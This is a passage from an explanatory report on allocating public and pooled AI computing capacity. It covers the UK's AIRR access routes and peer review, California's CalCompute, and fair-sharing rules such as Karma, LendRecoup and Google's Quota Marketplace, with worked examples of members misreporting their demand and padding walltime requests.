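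- scientific missions that the government chooses, with longer awards;
- dedicated capacity for two government bodies, the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for risks, and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies.

The two government bodies decide for themselves how to use their capacity. The roadmap guarantees them access but gives no percentage for any track.

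Within these tracks, the UK government has opened several routes to applicants. The largest recent one for researchers was its *AI open access call* (2026). Startups could apply under the terms in Sovereign AI's *Procurement*. The government's *Cloud access call* (2026) describes a pilot that offered credits with commercial providers.

| Route | Intended users | Size of award | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
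| Gateway | First-time users, and tests before a larger project | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | No closing date |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies developing products | Up to 20,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | No closing date |
| AI open access | Researchers and developers in priority fields | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours over 6 or 12 months | Closed July 17, 2026 |
| Sovereign AI | Startups of strategic importance | Up to 1 million GPU-hours each | Round closed |
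| Cloud pilot | Users of commercial cloud services | Cloud credits | Closed July 24, 2026 |

The routes without a closing date also offer the smallest allocations. A group that needs more than 20,000 GPU-hours has to wait for a call, and the government chooses the subjects and the timetable, which can be short. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) appeared on June 30 and closed on July 7, with defense and national security among its four subjects. A week is enough for a group that already has a proposal, but others would struggle to assemble a team and a plan.

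### Peer review inside a political frame

In the open access call, a ministry set the purpose but still relied on experts. Applicants had to work in one of six fields: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research or quantum technology. The call offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, about a sixth of the machine's maximum annual supply (5,448 chips × 8,760 hours ≈ 47.7 million) and enough for 160 projects of the smallest size or five of the largest.

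The applicants then reviewed one another. Each received up to five proposals to score, and anyone who missed the deadline forfeited their own application. Applicants may be tempted to mark down their rivals. To discourage this, the organizers divide applicants into pools, each with its own budget of hours, and assign reviews so that no one's scores affect the ranking of their own proposal. If members of one pool review only proposals in another, they can't gain hours for themselves by scoring harshly.

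The scores sort proposals into three tiers. Top-tier proposals get hours first, and middle-tier proposals may get what is left. When there are too few hours for a tier, the organizers choose partly by lottery. A lottery makes sense when reviewers cannot reliably tell proposals apart, since a half-point difference between two good projects may reflect only who read them. The review method also moves much of the reviewing work from staff and panels to the applicants. Operators had told Zachariadis and colleagues that this work, more than a shortage of hardware, limits how far allocation can grow.

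The ministry influences the choice of projects both before and after the scoring. The first criterion covers fit with the priority fields as well as credible results. The ministry and UK Research and Innovation, the public body that funds most British research, make the final decision together. They may also pause a running project to make room for urgent national needs.

Companies, unlike universities, also face a limit on how much of a project's eligible costs AIRR's free computing can cover. For a small company, the limit is 70% for early research and 45% for work closer to a product. The company has to pay the rest itself.

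### Who can change the split

The ministry can change how much time each group gets, as it did in 2026. In March it opened AIRR to startups through the Sovereign AI Unit, with access worth about £20 million a year, according to Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups*. In June the unit announced it was doubling the startups' computing time. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that more than 200 applicants had asked for over 67 million GPU-hours in three months. Isambard-AI and Dawn together could supply about 57 million in a year.

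Those figures show strong demand, though applicants who get computing for free have good reason to request a lot of it. The announcement did not explain where the additional hours would come from. New machines could have supplied them without taking time from anyone else, but if they came from existing machines, scientists lost time to companies without a decision they could see or contest. techUK, a trade association whose members include technology companies, had already asked for more detail about the new allocation model when the roadmap came out.

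The universities that host the machines do not control what they are used for either. The government plans to spend £750 million on another AI supercomputer, with a first phase due in early 2028. Under DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), the host will run the site and keep it secure, while DSIT remains responsible for who may use the machine and for what.

### California's unfinished plan

California has tried to settle who should design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, before building it. Nagar and Eaves noted in August 2025 that the bill proposing it, SB-53, contained no specifics and would only set up a body to study the idea. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill that September.

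The act provides for a 14-member consortium within the state's Government Operations Agency. Four members would come from universities and national laboratories, three from labor organizations, and three from public-interest groups such as consumer advocates. The other four would be technical experts. The consortium's framework is due by January 1, 2027, but this part of the act takes effect only once the legislature funds it. Workers and consumer groups would help decide what the pool is for, whereas government agencies decide this in NAIRR and AIRR. The state would still have to find money for the machines after the framework is finished.

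### Who benefits so far

Davies and Vipra compared public compute programs in several countries for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI. They interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts and held two roundtables. They found that academic researchers remain the main users of many programs, although governments increasingly want to serve companies and public bodies too. Applications that directly benefit the public, such as tools for public services, get much less attention.

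They also found that a program's users are sometimes not the people it was designed for. Researchers and companies that already know how to apply for supercomputer time are well placed to win more of it. Zachariadis and colleagues describe the same pattern in Britain, where the highest barriers face early-career researchers without an established supervisor and researchers in fields such as medicine and the social sciences. A newcomer may need to set up several accounts, write a formal proposal and learn specialist software before running anything.

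Many of the people left out would need little hardware. Davies and Vipra's interviewees thought that most researchers and startups mainly want technical help and small clusters of GPUs for development, and would rather get the GPUs on demand than bid for time on a huge shared machine. This suggests that AIRR's Gateway route may do more to widen access than its million-hour awards. But the evidence is mostly testimony from people who design, run or scrutinize programs, and a count of GPU-hours by type of user would be more convincing.

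Companies can also gain as suppliers. A government that buys Nvidia chips or hands out vouchers for Amazon's cloud may strengthen the companies whose dominance it hoped to reduce. Davies and Vipra recommend shielding public compute strategies from industry lobbying and attaching conditions to access. Open publication is the most common condition governments are considering, and few programs take a share of the profits from what users develop.

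### Should experts or politicians choose?

Expert reviewers can tell whether a method is likely to work and whether a project needs the hours it requests, which officials usually cannot. Review by specialists also protects research that is unfashionable or unwelcome to the government of the day. Such research is at risk in the United States, where NSF began cancelling grants in large numbers in April 2025. Government Executive reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body of the Trump administration, had judged the grants too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion, and that some concerned deepfake detection and other AI topics. These were research grants, not awards of NAIRR time, but NSF oversees both.

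Those who favor political direction reply that reviewers cannot settle the largest choices on merit. Fusion physicists can rank fusion proposals, but no expertise establishes whether fusion should get more time than cancer research. That depends on what a society values, and elected governments are accountable for such decisions in a way that review panels are not. Panels also tend to reward people with a record of using large machines. The open access call builds in this bias by including previous use of GPUs among its criteria.

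A government can also concentrate resources on a few large projects, whereas a panel with many good proposals may trim every award to fit more of them in. Trimming is harmless for small experiments but can ruin a large training run. A government can also support work that neither the market nor the academic disciplines would prioritize. Davies and Vipra suggest that AI safety research, for example, might get too little compute because it does not match commercial priorities. The AI Security Institute's guaranteed capacity on AIRR addresses this, and the University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* (2026) confirms that the institute uses Isambard-AI to study the risks of advanced systems.

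Defenders of peer review have good answers to both points. Concentrating compute helps only if the government picks the right projects, and it currently has few ways to check. Zachariadis and colleagues found that British facilities record how much time projects reserve but not how much useful work they do with it. One director told them that the amount of science a project produces is only weakly related to its allocation. A ministry that promises to favor impact therefore relies on applicants' forecasts, much as a review panel does. Political support can also disappear. Davies and Vipra note that the British government paused a supercomputer costing about £900 million.

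The guarantee for safety research also has a gap, because it covers the government's own institute but AI safety is not among the six fields in the open access call. An academic who wants to check the institute's conclusions would have to present the work as something else, such as developing new algorithms, or settle for a small award. NAIRR's stated goals are more favorable to safety research, since one of the four is advancing "AI interpretability, security and trust".

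Few countries rely on a single method. Zachariadis and colleagues describe China's system as centralized and led by strategic missions, while Japan's combines peer review with quotas and priority access. The American program is also moving toward missions. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes the next phase as speeding up innovation "aligned with national priorities". The operations center's deputy director told Bruch that its work fits the Genesis Mission, a White House program for scientific discovery with AI.

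Politicians have the best case for deciding how much computing time should go to medicine, safety or startups, while experts are better placed to choose which medical project deserves it. The open access call roughly follows this division, except that the ministry has a part in the final decision. AIRR as a whole follows it less well, because applicants can read the criteria for each call, but the roadmap does not state what share of the machines each call gets. If the ministry published those shares and announced changes in advance, researchers could at least see how much computing time they would lose to a decision such as the doubling for startups.

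## Can an allocation rule repay members who lend their share?

A member of a cooperative or consortium can withdraw its hardware, whereas a research group has none to withdraw if a ministry cuts its hours on a national machine. For example, a laboratory that has put eight GPUs into a pool can take them back if it keeps lending them in quiet weeks and then finds the queue full when it needs them. Researchers have designed rules that record such lending and repay it. No such rule can also keep every machine busy and remove every reason to lie, and the theory does not explain why anyone would buy the machines.

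### A model of lending

*Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) models a pool as a series of rounds, which could be hours or weeks. Member i contributes a fixed endowment of e(i) machines to every round, and the endowments total E. In round t, the member needs d(i,t) machines, reports a need, truthfully or not, and receives a(i,t). Each machine is worth 1 to the member up to its need and nothing beyond that, so the round is worth min(a(i,t), d(i,t)). U(i) is the sum of these values over the rounds so far. The rule must divide the machines in each round without knowing future needs.

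| Property | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | No machine goes to waste while a member still wants one | If a(i,t) < d(i,t) for any member i, then min(a(j,t), d(j,t)) summed over all members j equals E |
| Sharing incentives | At every point, an honest member has had at least as much use as its own machines would have given it | U(i) ≥ the sum of min(e(i), d(i,t)) over all rounds so far |
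| Strategyproofness | No member gains by misreporting its needs | U(i) with honest reports ≥ U(i) with any other reports |

An allocation is Pareto efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In this model, that reduces to the condition in the table, which a rule can only apply to the needs members report. If members lie, a rule may satisfy the condition for reported needs while machines run jobs that nobody much wants.

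Giving every member its own machines in every round, as if there were no pool, satisfies sharing incentives and strategyproofness but wastes any machines they leave idle.

### Rules without and with a memory

Static max-min fairness allocates machines in each round without regard to earlier rounds. It raises all members' allocations together, in proportion to their endowments, until a member has what it asked for. That member's allocation then stops rising, and the others keep rising until the machines run out. Freeman, Zahedi and colleagues (2018) proved in *Dynamic Proportional Sharing* that this rule has all three properties. A member that exaggerates its demand gains only machines it cannot use, and because the rule ignores past rounds, asking for less now does not bring it more later. A member can also always get its own endowment by asking for it.

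Zahedi and Freeman show the rule's flaw with a small example. Laboratories A, B and C own one machine each. A and B need two machines every week for three weeks. C needs none for the first two weeks and then six in the third.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A needs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| A gets | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| B needs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| B gets | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |
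| C needs | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| C gets | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On their own, A and B would have had three machine-weeks each and C one. Pooling added two machine-weeks of useful work, and both went to A and B. C lent its machine twice and still got only the one machine-week it would have had alone, which is enough to satisfy sharing incentives. *Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) showed that the gap between two members with the same average need can grow in proportion to the size of the pool.

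Dynamic max-min fairness evens out the total machine time each member has received since the start, relative to its endowment. By the start of week 3, A and B have had three machine-weeks each and C none, so C gets all three machines that week and everyone finishes with three machine-weeks. Unlike Slurm's fair-share score, which gives older use less weight, this rule counts all past use in full.

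But it can leave a member worse off than it would have been alone. Freeman and colleagues give a ten-week example in which three members each own three machines.

| | Light user | Moderate user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly need, weeks 1 to 9 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Need in week 10 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Total with its own machines only | 12 | 21 | 30 |
| Total under static max-min | 12 | 21 | 57 |
| Total under dynamic max-min | 18 | 18 | 54 |

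The dynamic rule treats having used little the same as having lent a lot, so in week 10 it gives all nine machines to the light user, whose total use is lowest. The moderate user loses all three of its own machines, despite having lent one every week for the previous nine weeks.

The rule also rewards lying. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (2021) finds the same weakness in a version for several types of resource. In another of Freeman and colleagues' cases, a member has one of the three machines in a pool and wants all three every week for three weeks. The member gets 3.375 machine-weeks if it is honest and 3.75 if it claims to need nothing in the first week.

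### Karma

Vuppalapati and colleagues designed Karma as an adjustable compromise. Its one setting, α, runs from 0 to 1 and fixes how much of its endowment a member can always have. With equal endowments, each round works as follows:

1. Each member gets what it needs, up to α times its endowment, without spending credits.
2. The rest of every endowment goes into a common stock, together with any guaranteed machines that their owners do not need.
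3. Members who want more borrow from the stock at one credit per machine. If the stock runs short, the member with the most credits goes first.
4. A member earns one credit for each of its unused guaranteed machines that somebody borrows. Everyone also receives (1 − α) times the endowment in free credits, as compensation for what went into the stock automatically.

When the stock exceeds demand, Karma first lends the machines of the donors with the fewest credits, so that those donors can catch up. In the three-laboratory example, α determines how much of its lending C gets back.

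| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Static max-min, or Karma with α = 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Karma with α = 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Dynamic max-min, which is Karma with α = 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A higher α protects members more this week but does less to even out their totals over time. Vuppalapati and colleagues tested α = 0.5 on a shared memory system, using 15 minutes of demand from 100 customers of the database company Snowflake. The best-served user got 1.5 times the allocation of the worst-served, compared with about 4 times under static max-min, and the system as a whole was just as busy under both rules. Users who had been hoarding their share had 17% to 60% more of their demand met once they lent what they did not need.

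The proofs cover only α = 0. In that case, a member never gains by exaggerating its needs. Understating them can gain it at most half of its honest total, and only if it knows what everyone will need in future. If it guesses wrong, it can lose far more. In a pool of ten, it could end up with a sixth of what it would have received by reporting honestly. This is good protection against casual lying, but Karma violates the sharing-incentives property whenever α is below 1, which matters more to a prospective member.

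### A ledger of loans

Zahedi and Freeman's own rule, LendRecoup, records what each member has lent and borrowed. Everyone starts with a balance, c(i), of zero. A member's balance plus its endowment is its credit-adjusted endowment, meaning what it can fairly claim this round. A member with one machine and two credits can claim three machines, and a member with one machine and a debt of one can claim none. Each round has four steps:

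1. If there are enough machines for everyone, every member gets what it asked for.
2. If not, the rule cuts each request down to the member's credit-adjusted endowment, or to zero if that is negative.
3. If the reduced requests would still take up every machine, the rule divides the machines in proportion to endowments, giving no one more than its reduced request. Otherwise it meets the reduced requests in full and gives the remainder to members whose totals are lowest for their endowments.
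4. Each member's balance changes by e(i) − a(i,t), so it gains one credit for every machine lent and loses one for every machine borrowed.

The rule nominally assigns leftover machines to members with little to run, so a member earns nothing for a machine that nobody borrowed.

In the three-laboratory example, C has two credits by week 3 and can claim three machines, while A and B have each borrowed one machine-week and can claim none. C gets all three machines, which brings each laboratory's total to 3 machine-weeks. A and B end with the same total they would have had alone, though they got more of it early, and the whole gain from pooling goes to C. Under static max-min, the whole gain went to the borrowers. For both lenders and borrowers to benefit, the pool would need a rule between these two, such as Karma with α = 0.5.

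LendRecoup and dynamic max-min give different allocations in the ten-week case. By week 10 the light user has 18 credits, the moderate user has 9, and the heavy user owes 27. LendRecoup gives the two lenders 4.5 machines each and the borrower none. This brings the totals to 13.5 machine-weeks for the light user, 22.5 for the moderate user and 54 for the heavy user, and all three have done better than they would have alone. Although the light user lent twice as much as the moderate user, it gets no more back that week, because the rule divides machines by endowment once both claims exceed what is available. Repayment can also be slow, and the heavy user still owes 24 machine-weeks after week 10.

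*Sharing is Caring* (Hossain, 2019) proposed a gentler rule for university laboratories that pool servers. Each laboratory first gets the capacity its own machines would have given it, and only the spare capacity goes to members in proportion to what they have lent, so no laboratory loses its own machines to a member it owes. But when every laboratory is busy, there is no spare capacity to repay lenders, and in the three-laboratory example the totals would again be 4, 4 and 1.

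### What credit fairness requires

Zahedi and Freeman call a rule credit fair if some system of balances, starting at zero, fits its allocations and meets five conditions:

1. A lender never loses credits and gains at most one per machine lent. A borrower never gains credits and loses at most one per machine borrowed.
2. If the other members together use more machines than they own, member i gains at least one credit for each extra machine.
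3. The total number of credits never grows.
4. A member that is not in debt can always have its own machines, and a debtor loses at most what it owes: a(i,t) ≥ min(d(i,t), e(i) + min(0, c(i))).
5. No member gets more than its credit-adjusted endowment while another that wants more gets less than its own.

The third condition prevents a pool from issuing more and more claims on the same machines. Dynamic max-min violates the fourth condition when it takes the moderate user's machines.

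A rule that is both credit fair and efficient also satisfies sharing incentives. A member receives less than its own machines would give it only while it is in debt, and it then gives back at most what it borrowed, so its total never falls below what it would have had alone. Efficiency is essential here because credit fairness alone allows a rule that gives members their own machines every week, under which nobody lends and so nobody is owed anything.

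| Rule | Efficient | Sharing incentives | Strategyproof | Credit fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Static max-min | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dynamic max-min | Yes | No | No | No |
| Karma, α between 0 and 1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Karma, α = 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| LendRecoup | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

### Why no rule gets everything

Zahedi and Freeman proved that no anonymous rule can be credit fair, efficient and strategyproof at once, which is why the last row of the table must contain a "No". An anonymous rule treats members alike apart from their endowments and reports. Whether a rule that treats some members differently based on their identity could have all three properties is an open question.

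The proof is a five-week example in which three laboratories again own one machine each. The properties other than strategyproofness determine every allocation in the example, so any rule with those properties makes the same allocations.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A needs | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| A gets if honest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
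| A gets if it lies | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B needs | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| B gets if A is honest | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B gets if A lies | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| C needs | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| C gets if A is honest | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| C gets if A lies | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5.5 |

Suppose A is honest. In week 1 it uses its own machine, and B borrows C's. In week 2 A and C each want two machines. B's is idle, and C gets it because C is owed one, which clears B's debt. A lends its machine in weeks 3 and 4. In week 5 it has two credits and wants all three machines, but B is out of debt and entitled to keep its own, so A gets two.

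Now suppose A claims in week 1 that it needs nothing, and B borrows two machines instead of one. In week 2 A and C have identical records, so an anonymous rule has to split the three machines evenly between them. B still owes a machine-week in week 5, so it has to give up its own machine, and A gets all three. A gave up one machine-week in week 1 and got back one and a half.

The lie does little harm to the pool as a whole, since the three laboratories get 15 machine-weeks of work done either way and A's extra half machine-week comes from C. To profit from it, A also has to know in week 1 what everyone will want in week 5. LendRecoup satisfies a weaker property, online strategyproofness, which means that lying in a given round cannot increase what a member gets in that round. That may be enough for a pool whose members plan only a few days ahead, but it is less reassuring when members know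 their conference deadlines a year in advance.

Freeman and colleagues proved a harsher result for pools in which a spare machine still has some value to its owner. A laboratory with no urgent work might use its GPU for a speculative run. Efficiency then requires the machine to go to whoever needs it more, even though its owner loses something by lending it. In such pools, no rule can combine efficiency with either sharing incentives or strategyproofness. They therefore proposed flexible lending, a token scheme that is strategyproof but guarantees members only half of what they would have had alone, though members got at least 98% in simulations.

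### How the rules did on real demand

Zahedi and Freeman compared the rules using May 2011 records from a Google cluster of about 12,500 machines. They simulated 50 members for 500 rounds of 15 minutes each (a little over five days) and ran the simulation 50 times. Each member's endowment equaled its average demand.

| Rule | Members worse off than alone | Lowest use, as a multiple of use alone | Lowest use per unit of endowment, relative to the median |
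|---|---|---|---|
| LendRecoup | 0% | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Static max-min | 0% | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Dynamic max-min | 35.8% | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| Karma, α = 0.5 | 36.5% | 0.96 | 0.41 |

Under dynamic max-min and Karma, more than a third of members would have done better outside the pool, though even the worst-off lost only about 4%. The theorems guarantee the zeros for LendRecoup and static max-min. Since static max-min, which is memoryless, also harmed nobody, only the last column supports choosing LendRecoup over it. There, LendRecoup did three times as well as static max-min but worse than dynamic max-min and Karma. Zahedi and Freeman warn that members with very low demand can distort this measure. When they measured each member's gain against what it would have had alone, the ratio of the lowest gain to the median was nearly the same under all four rules, between 0.83 and 0.87.

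The data cover requests for ordinary processors and predate large AI training runs by years. The model assumes that filling half of a request provides half its value, but a training job that needs 48 GPUs at once may be unable to use 24. It also drops unmet needs at the end of each round, whereas on a real cluster the job stays in the queue. Replaying a full academic year of records from a university GPU cluster would be a much better test.

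### Pools with old and new chips

All of these rules assume identical machines, but pools usually buy chips in batches and end up with several generations, as Empire AI has with its H100s and B200s. Some jobs run several times faster on the newer chips, while others barely benefit.

Mo, Xu and Lau (2024) proved in *Optimal Resource Efficiency with Fairness in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* that no rule that aims for the highest total training speed, a stronger goal than Pareto efficiency, can offer both sharing incentives and strategyproofness. Suppose laboratories A and B jointly own one old GPU and one new one. The new GPU runs A's jobs twice as fast as the old one and B's jobs five times as fast. If each laboratory's speed on the old GPU is 1, half of each GPU would give A a speed of 1.5 (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) and B a speed of 3.

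B makes better use of the new GPU, so the fastest arrangement gives A the old GPU and a quarter of the new one, which is just enough to bring A's speed up to 1.5. B gets the remaining three quarters and runs at 3.75, for a total of 5.25. If A falsely claims that the new GPU quadruples its speed, half of each GPU would appear to give it a speed of 2.5, and the rule has to give it three eighths of the new GPU. A's true speed rises to 1.75, a gain of 17%, and the total falls to 4.875.

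Mo and colleagues let administrators choose between two modes. The cooperative mode provides sharing incentives but relies on members to report their speeds honestly. The other mode removes the reason to lie by giving every member the same speedup over its own speed on the slowest chip. In the example, both laboratories would get a speedup of about 2.14, well below the 3 B could have had with half of each GPU, so B would have good reason to leave the pool. Measuring speeds instead of asking members for them might avoid this dilemma. Mo and colleagues run a short test of each type of job, but the member picks the job to test.

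### Buying, quitting and posing as two

Zahedi and Freeman take the endowments as given, and in their simulation each member owned as much as it used on average. A free-rider owns less than it uses. Suppose A owns one machine and needs two every week, while B owns two and needs one. Under LendRecoup, A borrows a machine every week and its debt keeps growing. The debt has no consequence for A as long as B doesn't need what it is owed, so A has no reason to buy a second machine.

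After ten weeks A owes ten machine-weeks. If B then needs three machines a week for ten weeks, A gets nothing during that time. A's total over the 20 weeks is 20 machine-weeks, exactly what it would have had alone, so the rule still provides sharing incentives. But if A leaves with its machine at the end of week 10, its total is 30. Because sharing incentives compare a member's total since the start with what it would have had alone, they give a debtor no reason to stay once repayment begins, unless it expects to borrow again. The pool could cap debts, but then B's spare machine would sometimes sit idle while A wanted it.

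Zahedi and Freeman assume a fixed list of members, so their theorems do not cover quitting. Vuppalapati and colleagues allow members to join and leave Karma. A newcomer starts with the average balance of the existing members, and the others' balances stay the same when someone leaves. This treats genuine newcomers reasonably, but a heavy borrower could leave and rejoin under a new name to wipe out its debt. The same policy would be worse with LendRecoup, whose balances add up to zero. When a debtor leaves, the average of the remaining balances is positive, so the debtor would return as a creditor.

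A member can also pose as several members without leaving. If three members get equal shares and one registers twice, its share rises from a third to a half. When a user has several types of job, Mo and colleagues prevent this by treating each type as a separate user and dividing the original user's weight among them. Endowments prevent it in the other rules, because two names with one machine each have no more weight than one name with two machines.

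A ledger also lets a member cheat by registering under two names. Suppose A, B and C own two machines each and use exactly two each for three weeks. In week 4 C needs nothing, and A and B could each use six. LendRecoup gives A and B three each. But if A had registered one machine under each of two names and run all its jobs under the first, that name would owe three machine-weeks by week 4 and the second would have three credits. A could then request nothing under the first name and claim four machines under the second, leaving B with two. A would have made its ordinary use of its own machines look like lending. It would still have to repay the first name's debt, unless it abandoned that name. Vuppalapati and colleagues proved that members who conspire under Karma with α = 0 can at most double their use, but their proof concerns members with separate needs, not one laboratory that can move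 its jobs between names. A pool of ten universities can check who its members are more easily than a volunteer network that anyone can join.

### When one job matters more than another

These rules are based on the number of machines, regardless of what the work is worth. Suppose laboratories A and B own one machine each and both want two machines in each of two weeks. A's work is worth 1 per machine in the first week and 0.1 in the second, and B's is the other way round. If both report honestly, every rule discussed so far splits the machines evenly, and each laboratory gets 1.1. If A took both machines in the first week and B took both in the second, each would get 2.

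Under LendRecoup, members could reach that result by hiding their less valuable needs. B asks for nothing in the first week, earns a credit, and uses it in the second. Understating a need counts as a lie in the model, but it is the only way for a member to signal that a job can wait.

Repaying members who lend their share does not always work. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) proved that rules which divide chip-hours regardless of what they are worth can be inefficient, whether members are honest or strategic. Suppose member B has nothing to run in the first week, member A has work worth 0.1 per machine that week, and both have work worth 1 per machine in the second week. Under LendRecoup, A would use its own machine in the first week but leave B's idle, because borrowing it would mean giving up a machine in the second week, when A's work is worth more.

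One remedy is to let members bid. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) describes a scheme, separate from Vuppalapati and colleagues' Karma, in which users bid credits according to how urgently they need the resource. Credits pass from those who take it to those who give way. In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) tested this on people recruited online, pairing them at random to bid against each other repeatedly. Almost everyone did better than under random allocation, even when their bids were three or four credits away from the best strategy. However, random allocation is easy to beat, and the experiment did not involve computing.

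Google has gone furthest in putting such a rule into practice. Its Quota Marketplace gives teams an income of credits and, about once a minute, sets a price for each type of AI chip at which demand matches supply. Sivan and colleagues report that the marketplace allocates several hundred thousand chips. For one popular type, an average of 93% of chips were in use, compared with 75% in a conventional pool of similar size. The gap is large, though the two pools may have differed in other ways.

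Sivan and colleagues proved that such a market is efficient even when jobs differ in value, provided that members can predict prices and are too small to affect them. A member that pays f times the average price gets at least 1/f of its fair share of chip-hours. A university that needs machines mainly before conference deadlines, when everyone else does too, might pay double the average price and get half its fair share. In the model, it would still be no worse off than on its own, because its credits would always have been enough to buy back the chip-hours it contributed.

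These assumptions fit a consortium of ten universities badly, since one large training run could move the price for everybody. Members could also manipulate prices. Google charges teams only for jobs that run, so a team could raise the price for others by bidding for a job too large to ever start. Google forbids its staff from deliberately disrupting others this way. Its managers also decide how many credits each business unit and team receives, and they can settle disputes. Independent universities have no common boss, so they would have to negotiate each member's credits among themselves.

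## What do pools do about members who give too little or claim too much?

Universities that share machines have no common boss, so they rely on the pool's rules, its usage records and the threat of less machine time to keep members from claiming too much or contributing too little. Excessive claims are easier to detect than low contributions, because the scheduler records what each user requested and how long the job ran.

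### Why users pad their requests

A user who submits a job also requests a walltime, the running time after which the scheduler stops the job. Zachariadis and colleagues model a padded walltime as a kind of insurance. A longer request makes it less likely that the scheduler will kill the job before it finishes, but the job usually waits longer. The user picks the walltime with the highest expected utility, which is the average of this quantity over the possible running times:

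V − κ × W − h

V is the value of the finished job, W is the wait in hours, κ is the value the user loses per hour of waiting, and h is any penalty for a bad estimate. A job the scheduler kills is worth nothing.

Suppose a finished job is worth 100, minus 1 for each hour of waiting. The job has a 50% chance of running for 6 hours, a 40% chance of running for 10 and a 10% chance of running for 20.

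| Requested walltime | Chance of finishing in time | Wait | Utility if the scheduler kills overruns | Same, with a charge of 0.5 per unused hour | Utility if overruns rejoin the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 50% | 2 hours | 49.0 | 49.0 | 92.0 |
| 10 hours | 90% | 6 hours | 84.6 | 83.6 | 92.8 |
| 20 hours | 100% | 12 hours | 88.0 | 82.5 | 88.0 |

If the scheduler kills jobs that exceed their requested time and doesn't charge for unused hours, the user does best by requesting 20 hours for a job that runs for 9 on average. A charge of 0.5 for each unused hour lowers the best request to 10 hours, but the scheduler then kills one job in ten after 10 hours, wasting the machine time those jobs used.

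Under the gentler rule in the last column, the scheduler interrupts a job that overruns, and the job resumes where it stopped after another 12 hours in the queue. The user now prefers to request 10 hours even without a penalty, because a low estimate only causes a delay. The rule works only for programs that save checkpoints. Zachariadis and colleagues included all three rules in their model but did not simulate them, so it is unclear how much padding each would prevent on a real cluster.

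### Reserved hours and useful hours

Zachariadis and colleagues argue that most pools reward excessive requests because they charge for the capacity a job occupies rather than the work it does. This is clearest for walltime. Empire AI, for example, charges for the time a job actually runs. A user who requests 20 hours for a job that finishes in 9 is charged only for 9, although the scheduler had to plan around the other 11.

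The argument is weaker for processors. A job that reserves eight GPUs but keeps only two busy uses credits for all eight, which should discourage an owner who is short of credits. But an owner with credits to spare has little reason to reserve fewer. If the pool later judges projects by how much of their allocation they used, the six idle GPUs count in the owner's favor.

Zachariadis and colleagues recommend that facilities also report useful work as a fraction of reserved capacity, which would be 25% in this example. They estimate that a common data standard and the new measure would cost British facilities about £190,000. That seems cheap, given that DiRAC alone spends about £2 million a year on electricity, some of which powers reserved machines that sit idle.

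### What shorter jobs do to the queue

In Experiment 3, Zachariadis and colleagues tested how the running times of one user's jobs affect everyone else. They took a busy period with 7,000 simulated jobs and shortened 20% of them. Weighted flow time, in the table below, adds up the time from submission to completion across all jobs, counting some more heavily than others.

| Schedule | Weighted flow time | Average wait (minutes) |
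|---|---|---|
| Original jobs, ordinary scheduler | 3,853,622 | 222.0 |
| Some jobs shortened, ordinary scheduler | 3,416,793 | 194.6 |
| Some jobs shortened, original order kept | 3,264,625 | 172.8 |
| Original jobs, full information | 2,926,142 | 89.5 |
| Some jobs shortened, full information | 2,513,687 | 65.6 |

The average wait fell by 27 minutes under the ordinary scheduler. It would have fallen by 49 minutes if the scheduler had kept the jobs in their original order, so re-ranking the queue lost almost half of the possible gain. Many jobs that the researchers had not changed also started earlier or later.

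The experiment does not measure the harm from padding, because the researchers shortened the actual jobs, whereas padding a request changes only the running time given to the scheduler. They describe a more direct test, which replays the same jobs using either requested or actual running times, but report no results from it.

A second part of the experiment assigned each of 500 jobs a deadline and a scientific value. A schedule computed with full information finished all of them on time and preserved all 2,388 units of value. First come, first served finished 341 on time, and the ordinary rules preserved 1,552 to 1,612 units. Yet those rules had shorter average waits (about 560 minutes compared with 1,055) and kept the machines busier (82% compared with 61%). A pool that tracks only wait times and utilization could miss a large loss of useful results.

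Zachariadis and colleagues take this as a reason to test schedulers that consider the value of each job. But in their own results, adding priority for deadlines or for value hardly changed the number of on-time jobs, which was 340 and 339 respectively. The full-information schedule probably did better mainly because it used information about future jobs. Asking users how urgent their work is would also give them another way to overstate their needs.

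### Credits that expire, and penalties that follow

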